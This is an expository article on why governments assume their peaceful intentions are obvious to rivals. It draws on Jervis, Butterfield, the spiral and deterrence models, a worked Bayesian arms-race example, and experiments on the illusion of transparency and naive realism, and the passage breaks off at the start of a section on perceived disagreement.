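# Why actors assume their own benevolence is obvious to their rivals

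## The assumption, and the theory of why states make it

Scholars of international relations have long studied how governments judge one another's intentions, and the wars and arms races that follow when they judge badly. A government that has no wish to attack anybody knows why it is buying weapons or signing an alliance, but its rival has to guess. Historians and political scientists have argued since about 1950 that leaders tend to forget this. They assume everyone can see that they are harmless, and so fail to recognise a rival's fear. The argument has four steps.

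1. We mean the rival no harm.
2. The rival knows that we mean no harm.
3. The rival arms anyway.
4. The rival must therefore be hostile, because a country that knows it is safe from us has no innocent reason to arm against us.

The conclusion is reasonable if the rival knows the state means no harm. If the rival doesn't know this, it may be arming out of fear just as easily as ambition, and leaders who read its new weapons as proof of hostility will answer with weapons of their own.

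The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the reasoning in nearly this form and found an example of it in a 1949 Senate hearing. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, arguing for the treaty that created NATO, told the senators that it concerned only armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally concluded that only a nation planning an attack had cause to fear it. Acheson agreed, and cited the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this view, even a sincere Soviet complaint about NATO would count as evidence of guilt rather than fear. Acheson was making a case in public, so the exchange is better evidence of what sounded natural at the hearing than of what he privately believed.

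### Terms for the parts of the error

Psychologists and intelligence analysts have names for habits of mind that would produce this reasoning, and some of the names are easy to confuse.

*Mirror imaging* means assuming that a rival shares one's own reasoning, values and view of the world. Leaders who see their own army as defensive suppose that the rival sees it that way too, which is one way they come to think the rival knows they mean no harm. The habit can also make a dangerous rival look safe. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper as saying that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler, wanted peace and so assumed that Hitler must want it too.

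The *illusion of transparency* is the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's feelings, preferences or intentions. It also leads actors to believe that their benevolence is obvious to rivals. A leader may know that the rival thinks differently and still feel that his own good intentions are visible.

In psychology, *naive realism* is the belief that one sees events as they are, so that people who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. This belief may help explain why a state infers hostility from a rival's weapons. If the state thinks the facts are plain to everyone, it will conclude that a rival who claims to be afraid is deluded or lying.

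The *mirror image* is distinct from mirror imaging. It refers to an observation that the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner published in 1961, after interviews in the Soviet Union, that two rivals held the same flattering picture of themselves and the same hostile picture of each other. The term describes a situation in which both sides begin by believing they mean no harm and end up believing the other is hostile, but it does not by itself explain how they get from one belief to the other.

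### Why a harmless rival would arm

These habits don't explain why a country with no aggressive plans would arm. Political scientists explain that with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis notes that people inside a country can usually protect themselves without frightening anyone, for example by barring the windows or moving to a quieter street. Between states, the means of defence are often means of attack too. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German fleet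 was an anti-British weapon, but in any quarrel Britain could take German colonies and trade hostage, which the Germans knew well and the British often overlooked. Between the wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. That may well have been true, but the British fleet was still capable of threatening Japan.

All of this can end badly even if nobody misreads anybody. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau about hunters surrounding a stag. If everyone stays at his post, they all eat well, but if one man runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay, and a hunter who voices doubts makes the others more likely to leave. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so a rival may trust the present government and still arm against a future one.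 Whether anyone can know another state's intentions at all is a separate dispute.

The four-step reasoning adds that leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. They think a military build-up costs only money. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, gives the example of Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, who argued that America should build up its arms when in doubt about the Soviet Union, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted some money if they were not. (Perle was describing the views of the senator he then worked for, though Jervis thought Perle shared them.) This argument leaves out the possibility that a Soviet government that was not aggressive would be frightened by the build-up and arm in response.

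The problem persists when one state becomes much stronger than the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. Jervis, writing about armies and missiles decades earlier, considered a milder case. He argued that a state that makes itself invulnerable by being more powerful than most others also acquires a base from which to exploit them. The weaker states grow apprehensive and arm. He preferred a passive kind of safety, where a state can survive being cheated or attacked but cannot menace anyone. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, menace its rivals, so they could rely only on its intentions, which they cannot see.

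### Butterfield on fear and counter-fear

The British historian Herbert Butterfield made the psychological part of the argument before Jervis did. His essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* opens with a few nineteenth-century prophets who foretold great wars between whole peoples without knowing which country would be the chief offender. In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, he described what he called Hobbesian fear, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common government would live in constant fear of one another.

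Butterfield addressed the reader as one of the two frightened parties. You feel your own fear of the other man vividly, but you cannot feel his fear of you, or even understand why he should be nervous, because you know that you mean him no harm and want nothing from him except guarantees of your own safety. You can never properly keep in mind that he cannot see your intentions, and so can never be as sure of them as you are. He has the same difficulty in understanding your fear of him.

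That passage makes two claims, one about information and one about psychology. The first is that each party knows its own motives from the inside but has only outside evidence of the other's, which would be true of even the most level-headed leaders. The second is that people forget this difference and behave as if their rival had the same inside knowledge of them. The security dilemma requires only the first claim, while the assumption of obvious benevolence depends on the second. Butterfield offered this as a historian's judgement about human beings and did not try to measure how often, or how badly, they forget.

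He also saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming the suspicion. John Herz, the political scientist who coined the phrase "security dilemma" at about the same time, thought instead that two adversaries could come to recognise fear behind conduct they had taken for hostility. Some later evidence supports Herz. By 1978 Jervis believed that most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and he cited a survey in which 36 percent of American military officers called Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

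### Jervis's hypotheses

Jervis's 1968 article turned remarks like Butterfield's into a list of fourteen hypotheses about how decision makers misread other states. The one closest to Butterfield's view is that actors who are not trying to hide their intentions tend to assume that others perceive them accurately. They rarely consider that others may be reacting to a much less favourable picture.

A related hypothesis has little to do with benevolence. People who have spent a long time drawing up a plan know what pattern to look for in their own actions, and they expect it to be equally clear to someone who took no part in the planning. Jervis took his example from George Quester's study of bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War. Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep limits on which targets they bombed. Each knew its own limits and the reasons for apparent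 exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side could see them too. Inaccurate bombing made matters worse, because neither air force realised what it was hitting.

Another hypothesis concerns how a government infers a rival's character from its conduct. A government tends to credit its own influence when others do what it wants, but looks for the cause inside the other country when they do something unwelcome. If the action hurts, the government tends to believe that the harm was intended. A government that reasons this way will seldom conclude that its own arms led the rival to arm.

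Self-regard also contributes to the assumption, because to understand how a rival sees its policy, a government may have to consider a picture of itself that it dislikes. Before the First World War, Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the British Foreign Office, tried to get his colleagues to do this but persuaded few of them. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the Empire must look like a huge giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes stretched out in every direction, who screams whenever anyone comes near.

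In *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), Jervis found it odd that statesmen know other governments' intentions are hard to read, yet think their own are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. So they rarely try to see their actions as an adversary would, although one might expect every foreign ministry to have an office for this. His cases suggest that leaders can make the same assumption about their resolve. In 1941 American leaders thought everyone knew that the United States would not fight a limited war and then settle, but many of Japan's leaders were counting on such a war.

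The fullest example in Jervis's writings is the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Acheson said there was no danger of the Chinese intervening to defend themselves, because they understood that America was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed it had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the attack to unremitting hostility. This example contains all four steps, and American leaders took the last one after China's intervention might have made them doubt the premise.

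India's record in the same period suggests that this fault does not come from a general lack of sympathy. Indian leaders understood the Chinese point of view clearly in 1950, when American troops were near China's border. But when China attacked India in 1962, they regarded the attack as unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. Jervis, who draws the comparison, describes a second bias that often accompanies this one, in which governments see threats even in moves that a disinterested observer would call partly cooperative, as John Foster Dulles did with Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Together, the two biases can lead each side to believe that it is cooperating and that the other is responding with hostility.

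Jervis drew on laboratory findings and a wide reading of diplomatic history, but he chose the cases, and he presented his claims as hypotheses. His view that leaders overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it rests on his observation that there "seem to be more cases" of overestimation. As he acknowledged in 1988, scholars also study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so nobody knows how accurately governments on good terms perceive each other. He names two exceptions to the usual pattern, in which leaders did credit a rival with fear, and both preceded wars: the British belief in the 1930s that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and the Israeli view before the 1973 war that Egypt feared an attack.

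He also defended some of the people he was describing. Evidence about intentions is nearly always ambiguous, and anyone who reaches a conclusion has to explain some of it away. Churchill interpreted news about Germany to fit what he already believed, much as Chamberlain did, but his belief happened to be right. A leader who accepts that he is probably overestimating a rival's hostility, and declines to correct for it, is also not necessarily mistaken, because he may judge that trusting an aggressor would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

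### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, compares two models of conflict that give incompatible practical advice. In the spiral model, two states that want only security become hostile because they misread each other. In the deterrence model, which is nearly the opposite, conflict comes from an aggressor who doubts the other side's resolve.

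| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rival wants | Security | Expansion |
| What the rival thinks of us | That we may be a menace | That we are no menace, and may not fight |
| The misreading that brings war | Each side exaggerates the other's hostility | The aggressor underestimates the defender's will |
| Effect of threats | They feed the rival's fear | They remove the rival's doubt |
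| Effect of concessions | They can calm the rival | They look like weakness |
| War that inspired the model | First World War | Second World War |

*Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser, 1992) lists the assumptions behind the deterrence model, including that the adversary understands the defender to be satisfied with what it has. Leaders who adopt the model therefore assume that their rival knows they mean no harm. They may be right about a particular rival, but they cannot cite the model as evidence.

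Jervis did not present the spiral model as the truth about international politics. In his 1968 article he sharply criticized the writers who had applied it to the Cold War, including Charles Osgood and Amitai Etzioni. They explained few historical cases, he wrote, and ignored the many in which the use of power had not been self-defeating. They also applied findings about individuals to whole governments without enough care. His main objection was that they assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was a basically satisfied power acting out of fear of the West. He thought the dispute between spiral theorists and deterrence theorists was fundamentally about what the Soviet Union wanted.

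Twenty years later Jervis warned that the two models only approximate the wars that inspired them. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought sooner, but war would still have come because both sides preferred it to the concessions that peace required. In 1914, governments may have judged one another's intentions fairly well, and even if they did not, their mistakes may not have been necessary for war to break out. Jervis added that rising hostility does not prove there is a spiral in his sense. The United States and Japan exchanged ever harsher measures through the 1930s and often misread each other. But Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent it. The two governments learned from the exchange how far apart they already were.

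A government preoccupied with the security dilemma may make the opposite error and treat an aggressor as if it were frightened. The British of the 1930s, convinced that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis says it helped destroy Europe.

Glaser's main complaint is that the two models leave out states that threaten their neighbours out of both insecurity and greed. Asking whether such a state is "really" defensive will not help a government much, because a policy that addresses only one of the state's motives can aggravate the other.

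Only one of the three kinds of spiral that Van Evera describes in *Three Types of Spirals*, a handout for an MIT course on the causes of war, involves the assumption that one's benevolence is obvious. In the first kind, governments know their measures will threaten others but see no other way to be safe. He calls that a tragedy, with no misperception in it. In the second, governments threaten on purpose because they wrongly expect threats to make the rival back down. Kaiser Wilhelm II is one of his examples. In the third, governments injure a rival's interests without realising it, often because they do not see that they are a threat, and then resent the reaction as unprovoked. His first example is the American advance to the Yalu. An arms race looks much the same from outside in every case, so anyone who blames a particular one on misplaced confidence in being understood has to show what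 the leaders thought the rival knew.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish the kinds of ignorance involved more precisely. They define mistrust as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception as imperfect observation of what the adversary does, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the adversary has seen or how much it currently trusts you.

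Their ancient example is Athens and Sparta. Sparta mistrusted Athens if it did not know whether Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It misperceived Athens if an Athenian officer acted more aggressively than his leaders wished and Sparta took the act for policy. There was a misunderstanding if Athens enlarged its navy and believed that neither side saw anything new in this, when in fact Sparta was alarmed. They find the same kind of misunderstanding over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defense secretary described his country's policy as unchanged and blamed China for the tension, while the Chinese defense minister said that outside forces were altering the status quo. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island that year was consistent with existing policy, but China regarded it as a significant escalation.

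A leader's mistaken belief that a rival knows he means no harm is a form of misunderstanding, because it is a belief about the rival's trust. It is an extreme form because the leader is certain that the rival trusts him.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simplest model shows how much conflict can arise without this assumption. Two players each choose a dovish or a hawkish action. A normal player wants both to act dovishly, while a bad one always acts hawkishly. Each player knows how likely the other thinks he is to be bad, so neither misjudges how he is seen. If that likelihood is high enough on either side, both players act hawkishly even when both are normal. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had studied a one-shot model like this and concluded that conflicts between two states that only want security should be a small share of the total, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky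 reply that when the game repeats, such conflicts can stay substantially likely even as the chance of misreading any single action shrinks towards zero. These results are theorems about models and don't show how often governments face the conditions the models describe.

### A worked example

An example shows how false confidence about a rival's trust can distort an otherwise sensible inference. The states and numbers are invented, but the game is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simplest one with the payoffs rescaled.

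States A and B each decide whether to arm or hold back. A defensive state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other side holding back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- arming is worth 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3. So even a defensive state that prefers peace to every other outcome will arm if it thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is below 2/3.

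Suppose B is defensive but thinks there is a 0.5 chance that A will hold back. Holding back is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 to B, and arming is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so B arms out of fear.

A is also defensive, and thinks this is obvious. It believes that B puts the chance of A holding back at 0.95. A defensive B would then get 3.8 from holding back and 2.95 from arming, so A expects a defensive B to hold back. Allowing for accidents and disobedient officers, A estimates that a defensive B would arm 10% of the time. An aggressive B would always arm. A starts out 80% sure that B is defensive, so it puts the overall chance of B holding back at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. That is above 2/3, so A holds back.

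Then A sees that B has armed, and revises its opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

- chance that B is defensive and arms: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- chance that B is aggressive and arms: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20
- chance that B is defensive, given that it armed: 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20) = 0.286, or about 29%

Now suppose that A had known how frightened B was. It would have expected a defensive B to arm nearly always, say 90% of the time:

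- chance that B is defensive and arms: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- chance that B is aggressive and arms: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20
- chance that B is defensive, given that it armed: 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20) = 0.783, or about 78%

A saw the same act and used the same formula both times, so the whole gap between 29% and 78% comes from what A believes B thinks of A.

The gap also determines whether reassurance is worth trying. Suppose A could convince B of its good intentions, so that a defensive B would hold back 90% of the time. If A thinks there is a 78% chance that B is defensive, it would put the chance of B holding back at 0.783 × 0.9 = 0.70, just above the 2/3 it needs, and both could hold back. At 29%, that chance falls to 0.286 × 0.9 = 0.26, and A would arm however well the reassurance went. A will also arm, without any illusions, in Van Evera's tragic spiral, where it knows about B's fear but cannot calm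 it. It then puts the chance of B holding back at only about 8% (0.783 × 0.1).

If B is an aggressor, knowing that B might arm out of fear makes it harder for A to recognize the aggression. Suppose B arms five times in a row, and each time A expects a frightened, defensive B to arm with probability 0.9 and an aggressive B to arm for certain. The odds that B is defensive start at 4 to 1 and shrink by a factor of 0.9 each time, to about 2.4 to 1, which leaves A still 70% sure that B means no harm. A therefore learns very little from counting weapons and needs evidence that fear cannot explain. Jervis observed that the appeasers got such evidence about Hitler only when he took over Czechoslovakia. As long as he had demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his actions fitted a limited aim as well as an unlimited one.

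## Experiments on how visible people think their intentions are

State A in the example above mistakenly thinks B sees a 0.95 chance that A will hold back, when B actually puts the chance at 0.5. Nobody has measured a gap like that between two governments. Psychologists have measured similar gaps between individuals by asking one person to predict how others will perceive him and then asking the others how they perceive him. Participants usually overestimate how well others can read them.

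The standard explanation is anchoring. People judge how they look from outside by starting with their own vivid experience, then adjust too little for the fact that nobody else is having it. In a 1999 review, *The Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency*, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Kenneth Savitsky used this habit to explain both the illusion of transparency and the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others notice one's behaviour and appearance. In *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment* (Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky, 2000), participants who put on a T-shirt with a flattering or embarrassing picture overestimated how many observers would remember it. People in a group discussion also overestimated how much their own positive and negative remarks had stood out to the others. A government that expects its rival to remember a conciliatory speech may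 be making the same mistake.

Elizabeth Newton gave the best-known demonstration of the mechanism in her Stanford doctoral dissertation. She asked people to tap out a well-known song for a listener to name. Tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named about 3 percent. Listeners heard the taps without the tune and words that tappers heard in their heads. Tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, so the gap between expected and actual understanding should be much smaller in ordinary communication.

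### Lies, drinks and emergencies

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec reported three sets of studies in *The illusion of transparency* (1998). In the first, participants told lies and estimated how many people would detect them. According to *The Illusion of Transparency* (2010), a post on the popular psychology blog You Are Not So Smart, about half of the liars thought they had been caught, but about a quarter had been.

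In the second set, participants tried to hide their disgust at a bad-tasting drink. *The effect of display rules on illusion of transparency in children* (Benedetti, Dawson and colleagues, 2009) describes how twenty-five students each sipped fifteen drinks, five of them unpleasant, while keeping a neutral face. After each sip they predicted how many of ten observers would identify the taste correctly from a video. For the unpleasant drinks they predicted an average of 4.91 observers, but the actual number was 3.56. An observer who picked five of the fifteen drinks at random would identify any given unpleasant one a third of the time, or 3.33 observers in ten, so the students' faces revealed almost nothing. The students still expected to fool about half of the observers, so they did not greatly overestimate how visible their disgust was.

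The last pair of studies concerned emergencies. People who think something may be wrong often look unconcerned while they check whether anyone else is worried. Gilovich and his co-authors found that participants overestimated both how apparent their alarm was to observers and how well they could read other people's expressions. Worried people can therefore each conclude that nobody else is worried. Two frightened states can misread each other in much the same way, though they see each other's weapons rather than calm faces.

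These studies are awkward to apply to a harmless state because, as Benedetti and colleagues report, the 1998 participants showed no illusion when they told the truth or sipped a pleasant drink. The illusion seemed to depend on emotional arousal. A liar is nervous and feels that his nerves must show, but a person telling the truth has no such feeling. A leader who means no harm, and says so, is more like the truth-tellers. He may feel his fear of the rival keenly, as Butterfield thought, but having no plans to attack anyone may not feel like anything. The 1998 studies are therefore better evidence that a government will think its fear is visible than that it will think its peaceful intentions are.

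### Negotiators

Bargaining experiments come closer to rivalry, because the two parties want different things and each has reason to wonder what the other wants. Jacquie Vorauer and Stephanie-Danielle Claude reported in 1998 that negotiators overestimated how easily others could identify their goals.

Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who were trying to conceal their preferences thought they had revealed more than they had. In a second study, experienced negotiators tried to convey some of their preferences and overestimated how well their partners could discern them. This study supplies some of what the lying and drinking studies lack, because its participants were practised at the task and had nothing to hide on the points they were trying to convey.

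A negotiator's preferences are fairly simple to communicate. If a seller wants a quick sale more than a high price, the buyer has little reason to doubt it once he understands it. A promise not to exploit the buyer later is harder to believe. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) proposes that negotiators expect less honesty from their counterparts than they meet. If that is right, an honest negotiator faces two obstacles, because the other side understands less of his position than he supposes and is too quick to doubt what it does understand.

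Some evidence suggests that people also misjudge their standing with members of another group. In one Canadian experiment, pairs of participants played the buyer and seller of a car. White participants paired with an Aboriginal partner expected to be seen more favourably than those paired with another White person did. The Aboriginal partners' actual impressions did not match this expectation. Because the experiment concerned being well regarded, it is closer to the assumption of obvious benevolence than an experiment about drinks, though a car sale involves no threat.

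Dominant states may not be especially prone to the illusion. History News Network's blog post *Why Your Negotiations Are Doomed (And How to Rescue Them)* gives a second-hand account of research in which negotiators with less power were more prone to such mistakes than those with more. A strong state that thinks its benevolence is obvious may do so for some other reason, such as having little need to find out what weaker states think.

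### Speakers and listeners

Communication researchers have measured the same overestimate in people who are trying to get a meaning across. In 2002 Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had speakers say ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", with one meaning in mind. Most speakers overestimated how well listeners understood them. A speaker who means that the man is on the bicycle hears a clear pause after "woman" that the listener doesn't hear. In 2005 Justin Kruger and colleagues found the same thing with sarcasm in email. Writers hear the sarcastic tone as they type, but readers see only the words.

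Lau, Geipel and colleagues, in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether this holds even when the listener doesn't know the speaker's language. For the preregistered study, they recruited 240 native Mandarin speakers, nearly all in Beijing, and divided them into pairs of a speaker and a listener, who sat back to back. The speaker said twelve ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could be an accusation of infidelity, a suspicion about a planned surprise, anger at someone who was half an hour late, or a friendly question. The speaker had to convey one of the meanings by voice alone, and the listener had to identify it. Both had an incentive to succeed. The speaker then estimated whether the listener had understood, and whether someone who knew no Chinese would understand a recording. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese listened to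 the recordings, with the phrases and their possible meanings written out in English.

| Listeners | Meanings correctly identified | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' estimate of themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| American, with no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Guessing would have produced 25 percent, so the Americans did learn something from tone of voice. Lau and colleagues emphasise how little the language barrier reduced the speakers' confidence, and it is odd to expect someone who doesn't understand the language to grasp half of what one means. But the speakers lowered their estimate by 20 points for the Americans, when the true rate fell by only 9, so their error shrank from 26 points to 15. People who know about a specific obstacle to being understood may therefore correct heavily for it and still be overconfident, because they were too confident to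 begin with.

The study also shows why such errors can go unnoticed. In 61 percent of cases, the Chinese speaker and listener both believed that the message had got through, and in about half of those cases (48 percent) they were both wrong, so neither had any reason to ask. Confidence was also only weakly related to accuracy. The average correlation between the two was 0.23 for the Chinese speakers, 0.17 for their listeners, and 0.09 when the speakers rated their confidence in the Americans.

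Participants could not reply to one another, and Lau and colleagues are more tentative about conversation, in which people ask questions and repair mistakes. Their results apply more readily to a televised speech or a defence white paper than to talks between two foreign ministers. But conversation does not always prevent misunderstandings. They describe a man named Y. Bassok, whose travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. When he said "Y", she heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He told her that Y was his initial and spelled out B, A, S, S, O, K. She heard the last two letters as "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

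Professionals with a great deal at stake make similar errors. Lau and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the departing and incoming interns differed on which piece of information was most important, although both thought the handover had gone well.

### What causes the overestimate

Psychologists disagree about how much of this comes from anchoring on one's own experience. A rival explanation is the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging how someone else will interpret the same evidence. On that account, a speaker who knows the intended meaning overestimates how clear it is to others, and anyone else who knew it would do the same. Keysar and Henly told overhearers the meaning before they listened to the speaker, and the overhearers did not overestimate as the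 speakers did. Van Boven and colleagues also ruled out the curse of knowledge as a full explanation of their findings on negotiators. But later experiments with unpleasant drinks suggested that it explained part of the illusion.

Neither account explains why Kruger's email readers and both of Lau's groups of listeners overestimated their own understanding, since they had no private intention to project onto anyone. Lau and colleagues suggest that general overconfidence contributes, because people rarely get full feedback on how well they communicate.

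If knowledge alone caused the illusion, every official briefed on a policy would share the leader's belief that its purpose was plain. If the illusion comes from being the person who acts, an official who knows the policy but had no hand in it might judge better than the leader how it looks abroad. The overhearers' results support the second view, as does Jervis's hypothesis about planners.

### Replications

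The best evidence that speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them comes from the part of Lau's study in which speakers and listeners shared a language. That part was preregistered, used 120 pairs, and reproduced the earlier finding.

The replication record for the 1998 studies is weaker. Mark Holder and Christopher Hawkins used a similar drinks method in 2007 and found the illusion again, both when tasters hid their expressions and when they let them show. Women were worse than men at hiding disgust but no more prone to the illusion. Benedetti and colleagues tested 25 young children at a small private school and found nearly the reverse of the adult pattern, with no illusion for unpleasant drinks and a modest one for pleasant drinks. They attributed this to the children's inability to keep a straight face. On a scale where 3 meant no expression, the two observers gave the children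 an average of 2.32 for the unpleasant drinks, so the children were right to think that their disgust showed. The children also rated their own faces instead of predicting how many observers would guess correctly, so their results are only loosely comparable with the 1998 figures.

In another variation, participants read true and false memories aloud to an audience. They overestimated how many listeners would correctly identify the liar, as participants had in 1998. They also overestimated how many would think the liar was them. If the honest participants did this too, they expected more suspicion than they met, which is the opposite of assuming that their honesty was obvious.

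Savitsky and Gilovich extended the work to public speaking in 2003 and found that speakers overestimated how nervous they looked. When speakers learned about this illusion of transparency beforehand, both they and the observers gave the speakers better ratings. A 2007 study of social anxiety, which Benedetti and colleagues cite, found the illusion equally strong whether or not the observers were experts evaluating the performance.

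None of these experiments repeats the 1998 procedures unchanged on a large new sample. The negotiation studies, which matter most for an argument about rivals, appear to have no direct replication.

### Applying the illusion to statesmen

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon applied this research to foreign policy. They listed the illusion of transparency among the biases that tend to make leaders more suspicious and readier for conflict, along with reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Their reasoning about a leader who means no harm follows the four steps set out earlier, but uses an experimental finding in place of Butterfield's and Jervis's historical judgement. They claimed that the errors tend to push leaders towards conflict, not that hawks are always wrong.

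Applying these experiments to governments assumes that people misjudge how visible a policy is much as they misjudge how visible a feeling is. Most of the experiments concerned something the participant was feeling, wanting or trying to say at that moment, and observers usually had to choose among a few possibilities. A rival government has to judge what another state will do several years later, perhaps under different leaders, and that state's current leader may not know either.

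Kahneman and Renshon's argument also assumes that failing to understand a message is like refusing to believe it. Lau's listeners had no reason to think the speaker was deceiving them. A rival may understand a reassurance perfectly and think it is a lie, and almost none of the experiments measured that. Research on lie detection suggests that the difference is large. Laboratory observers tend to believe people. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) give average accuracy rates of 61 percent for truths and 48 percent for lies, so observers believed 61 percent of true statements and 52 percent of false ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a leader's assurance is sincere, and reads people as well as these observers do. If the leader seems truthful, the chance of sincerity rises only to 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.52), or 54 percent. A sincere manner is very weak evidence, and a government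 that remembers past deceptions may begin well below even odds.

Leaders do not necessarily make a bigger mistake than students, because they know that rivals are suspicious and may correct for it, as the Chinese speakers corrected for the language barrier. Lau and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Savitsky and others in which people overestimated how well they had communicated more with close friends than with strangers. If closeness strengthens the illusion, a government may be more likely to misjudge what its allies understand than what its enemies understand.

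Anchoring on oneself can also produce an unflattering picture. People who have just met tend to underestimate how much the other person likes them. *The Liking Gap in Conversations* attributes this to people's worries that they talked too much or seemed boring, which they use as a starting point for guessing what the other person thinks of them. A leader will overestimate a rival's trust only if he views his own motives favourably.

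Most participants in the early research were American undergraduates, and some biases common in American samples do not appear in East Asian ones. Abbe (2026) reviews the cross-cultural research in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, and concludes that Americans are more prone than East Asians to project their own point of view onto others. Lau's Chinese speakers also showed the illusion, so it is not unique to Americans, though nobody has shown that it is equally strong in both countries. Abbe also argues that competition tends to amplify bias when accurate perception matters most. If so, laboratory results from cooperative tasks could understate the problem between rivals.

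The size of these errors limits what they can explain by themselves. In the worked example, B needed a trust in A of 2/3 to hold back, and its actual trust was 0.5. If A overestimates B's trust by 26 points, as Lau's speakers did with Chinese listeners, it will put it at 0.76. It will then expect a defensive B to hold back, and will take B's weapons as a sign of hostility. If A overestimates by 15 points, as the speakers did with Americans, it will put B's trust at 0.65, just under the threshold, and will understand that B might arm out of fear. (The experiments did not measure trust, so this example borrows only the size of the errors.) Even the larger error makes no difference when B is very frightened. If B's actual trust is 0.3, A will put it at 0.56 and still expect B to arm. An error of the size found in the experiments therefore misleads A only when B is already fairly close to trusting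 it enough to hold back. To account for Acheson's confidence about China in 1950, the illusion would have to be much stronger in statesmen than in the people psychologists have tested, or some other error would have to add to it.

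## Experiments on how people judge their own motives and an opponent's

The illusion of transparency does not make people think badly of those who misread them. A speaker who learns that his listener chose the wrong meaning can just repeat the sentence. A government that treats a rival's fear as a sign of hostility must also have some explanation for why anyone would misread its intentions, and naive realism is one source of such explanations.

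The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out naive realism in 1996 as three tenets:

1. I see the world objectively and without bias.
2. Other people will reach the same conclusions as I do, as long as they have the same information and think about it rationally.
3. Anyone who doesn't reach them must be ignorant, irrational or biased.

The third tenet implies that a government that sees nothing threatening in its own conduct will attribute a rival's professed fear to ignorance, poor reasoning or an ulterior motive, and the motive it will most readily suspect in a rival is malice.

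Ignorance is the most hopeful of these explanations, because information can correct it. Harvard Law Record's *Stanford prof Lee Ross shares conflict resolution tips* reports Ross telling an audience that naive realism makes people eager to start negotiating and then frustrated when the other side isn't quickly persuaded. The Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* describes another talk, in which he traced the appeal of dialogue groups to the belief that opponents would agree with us if they listened. Once they have listened and still disagree, ignorance no longer explains the disagreement. By this logic, a government that has explained its missile defences to a nervous rival for ten years may think worse of that rival than a government that had never explained them would.

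### How far apart opponents think they are

Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, found that people mostly overestimate how much their opponents disagree with them, although one might expect naive realists to underestimate it.

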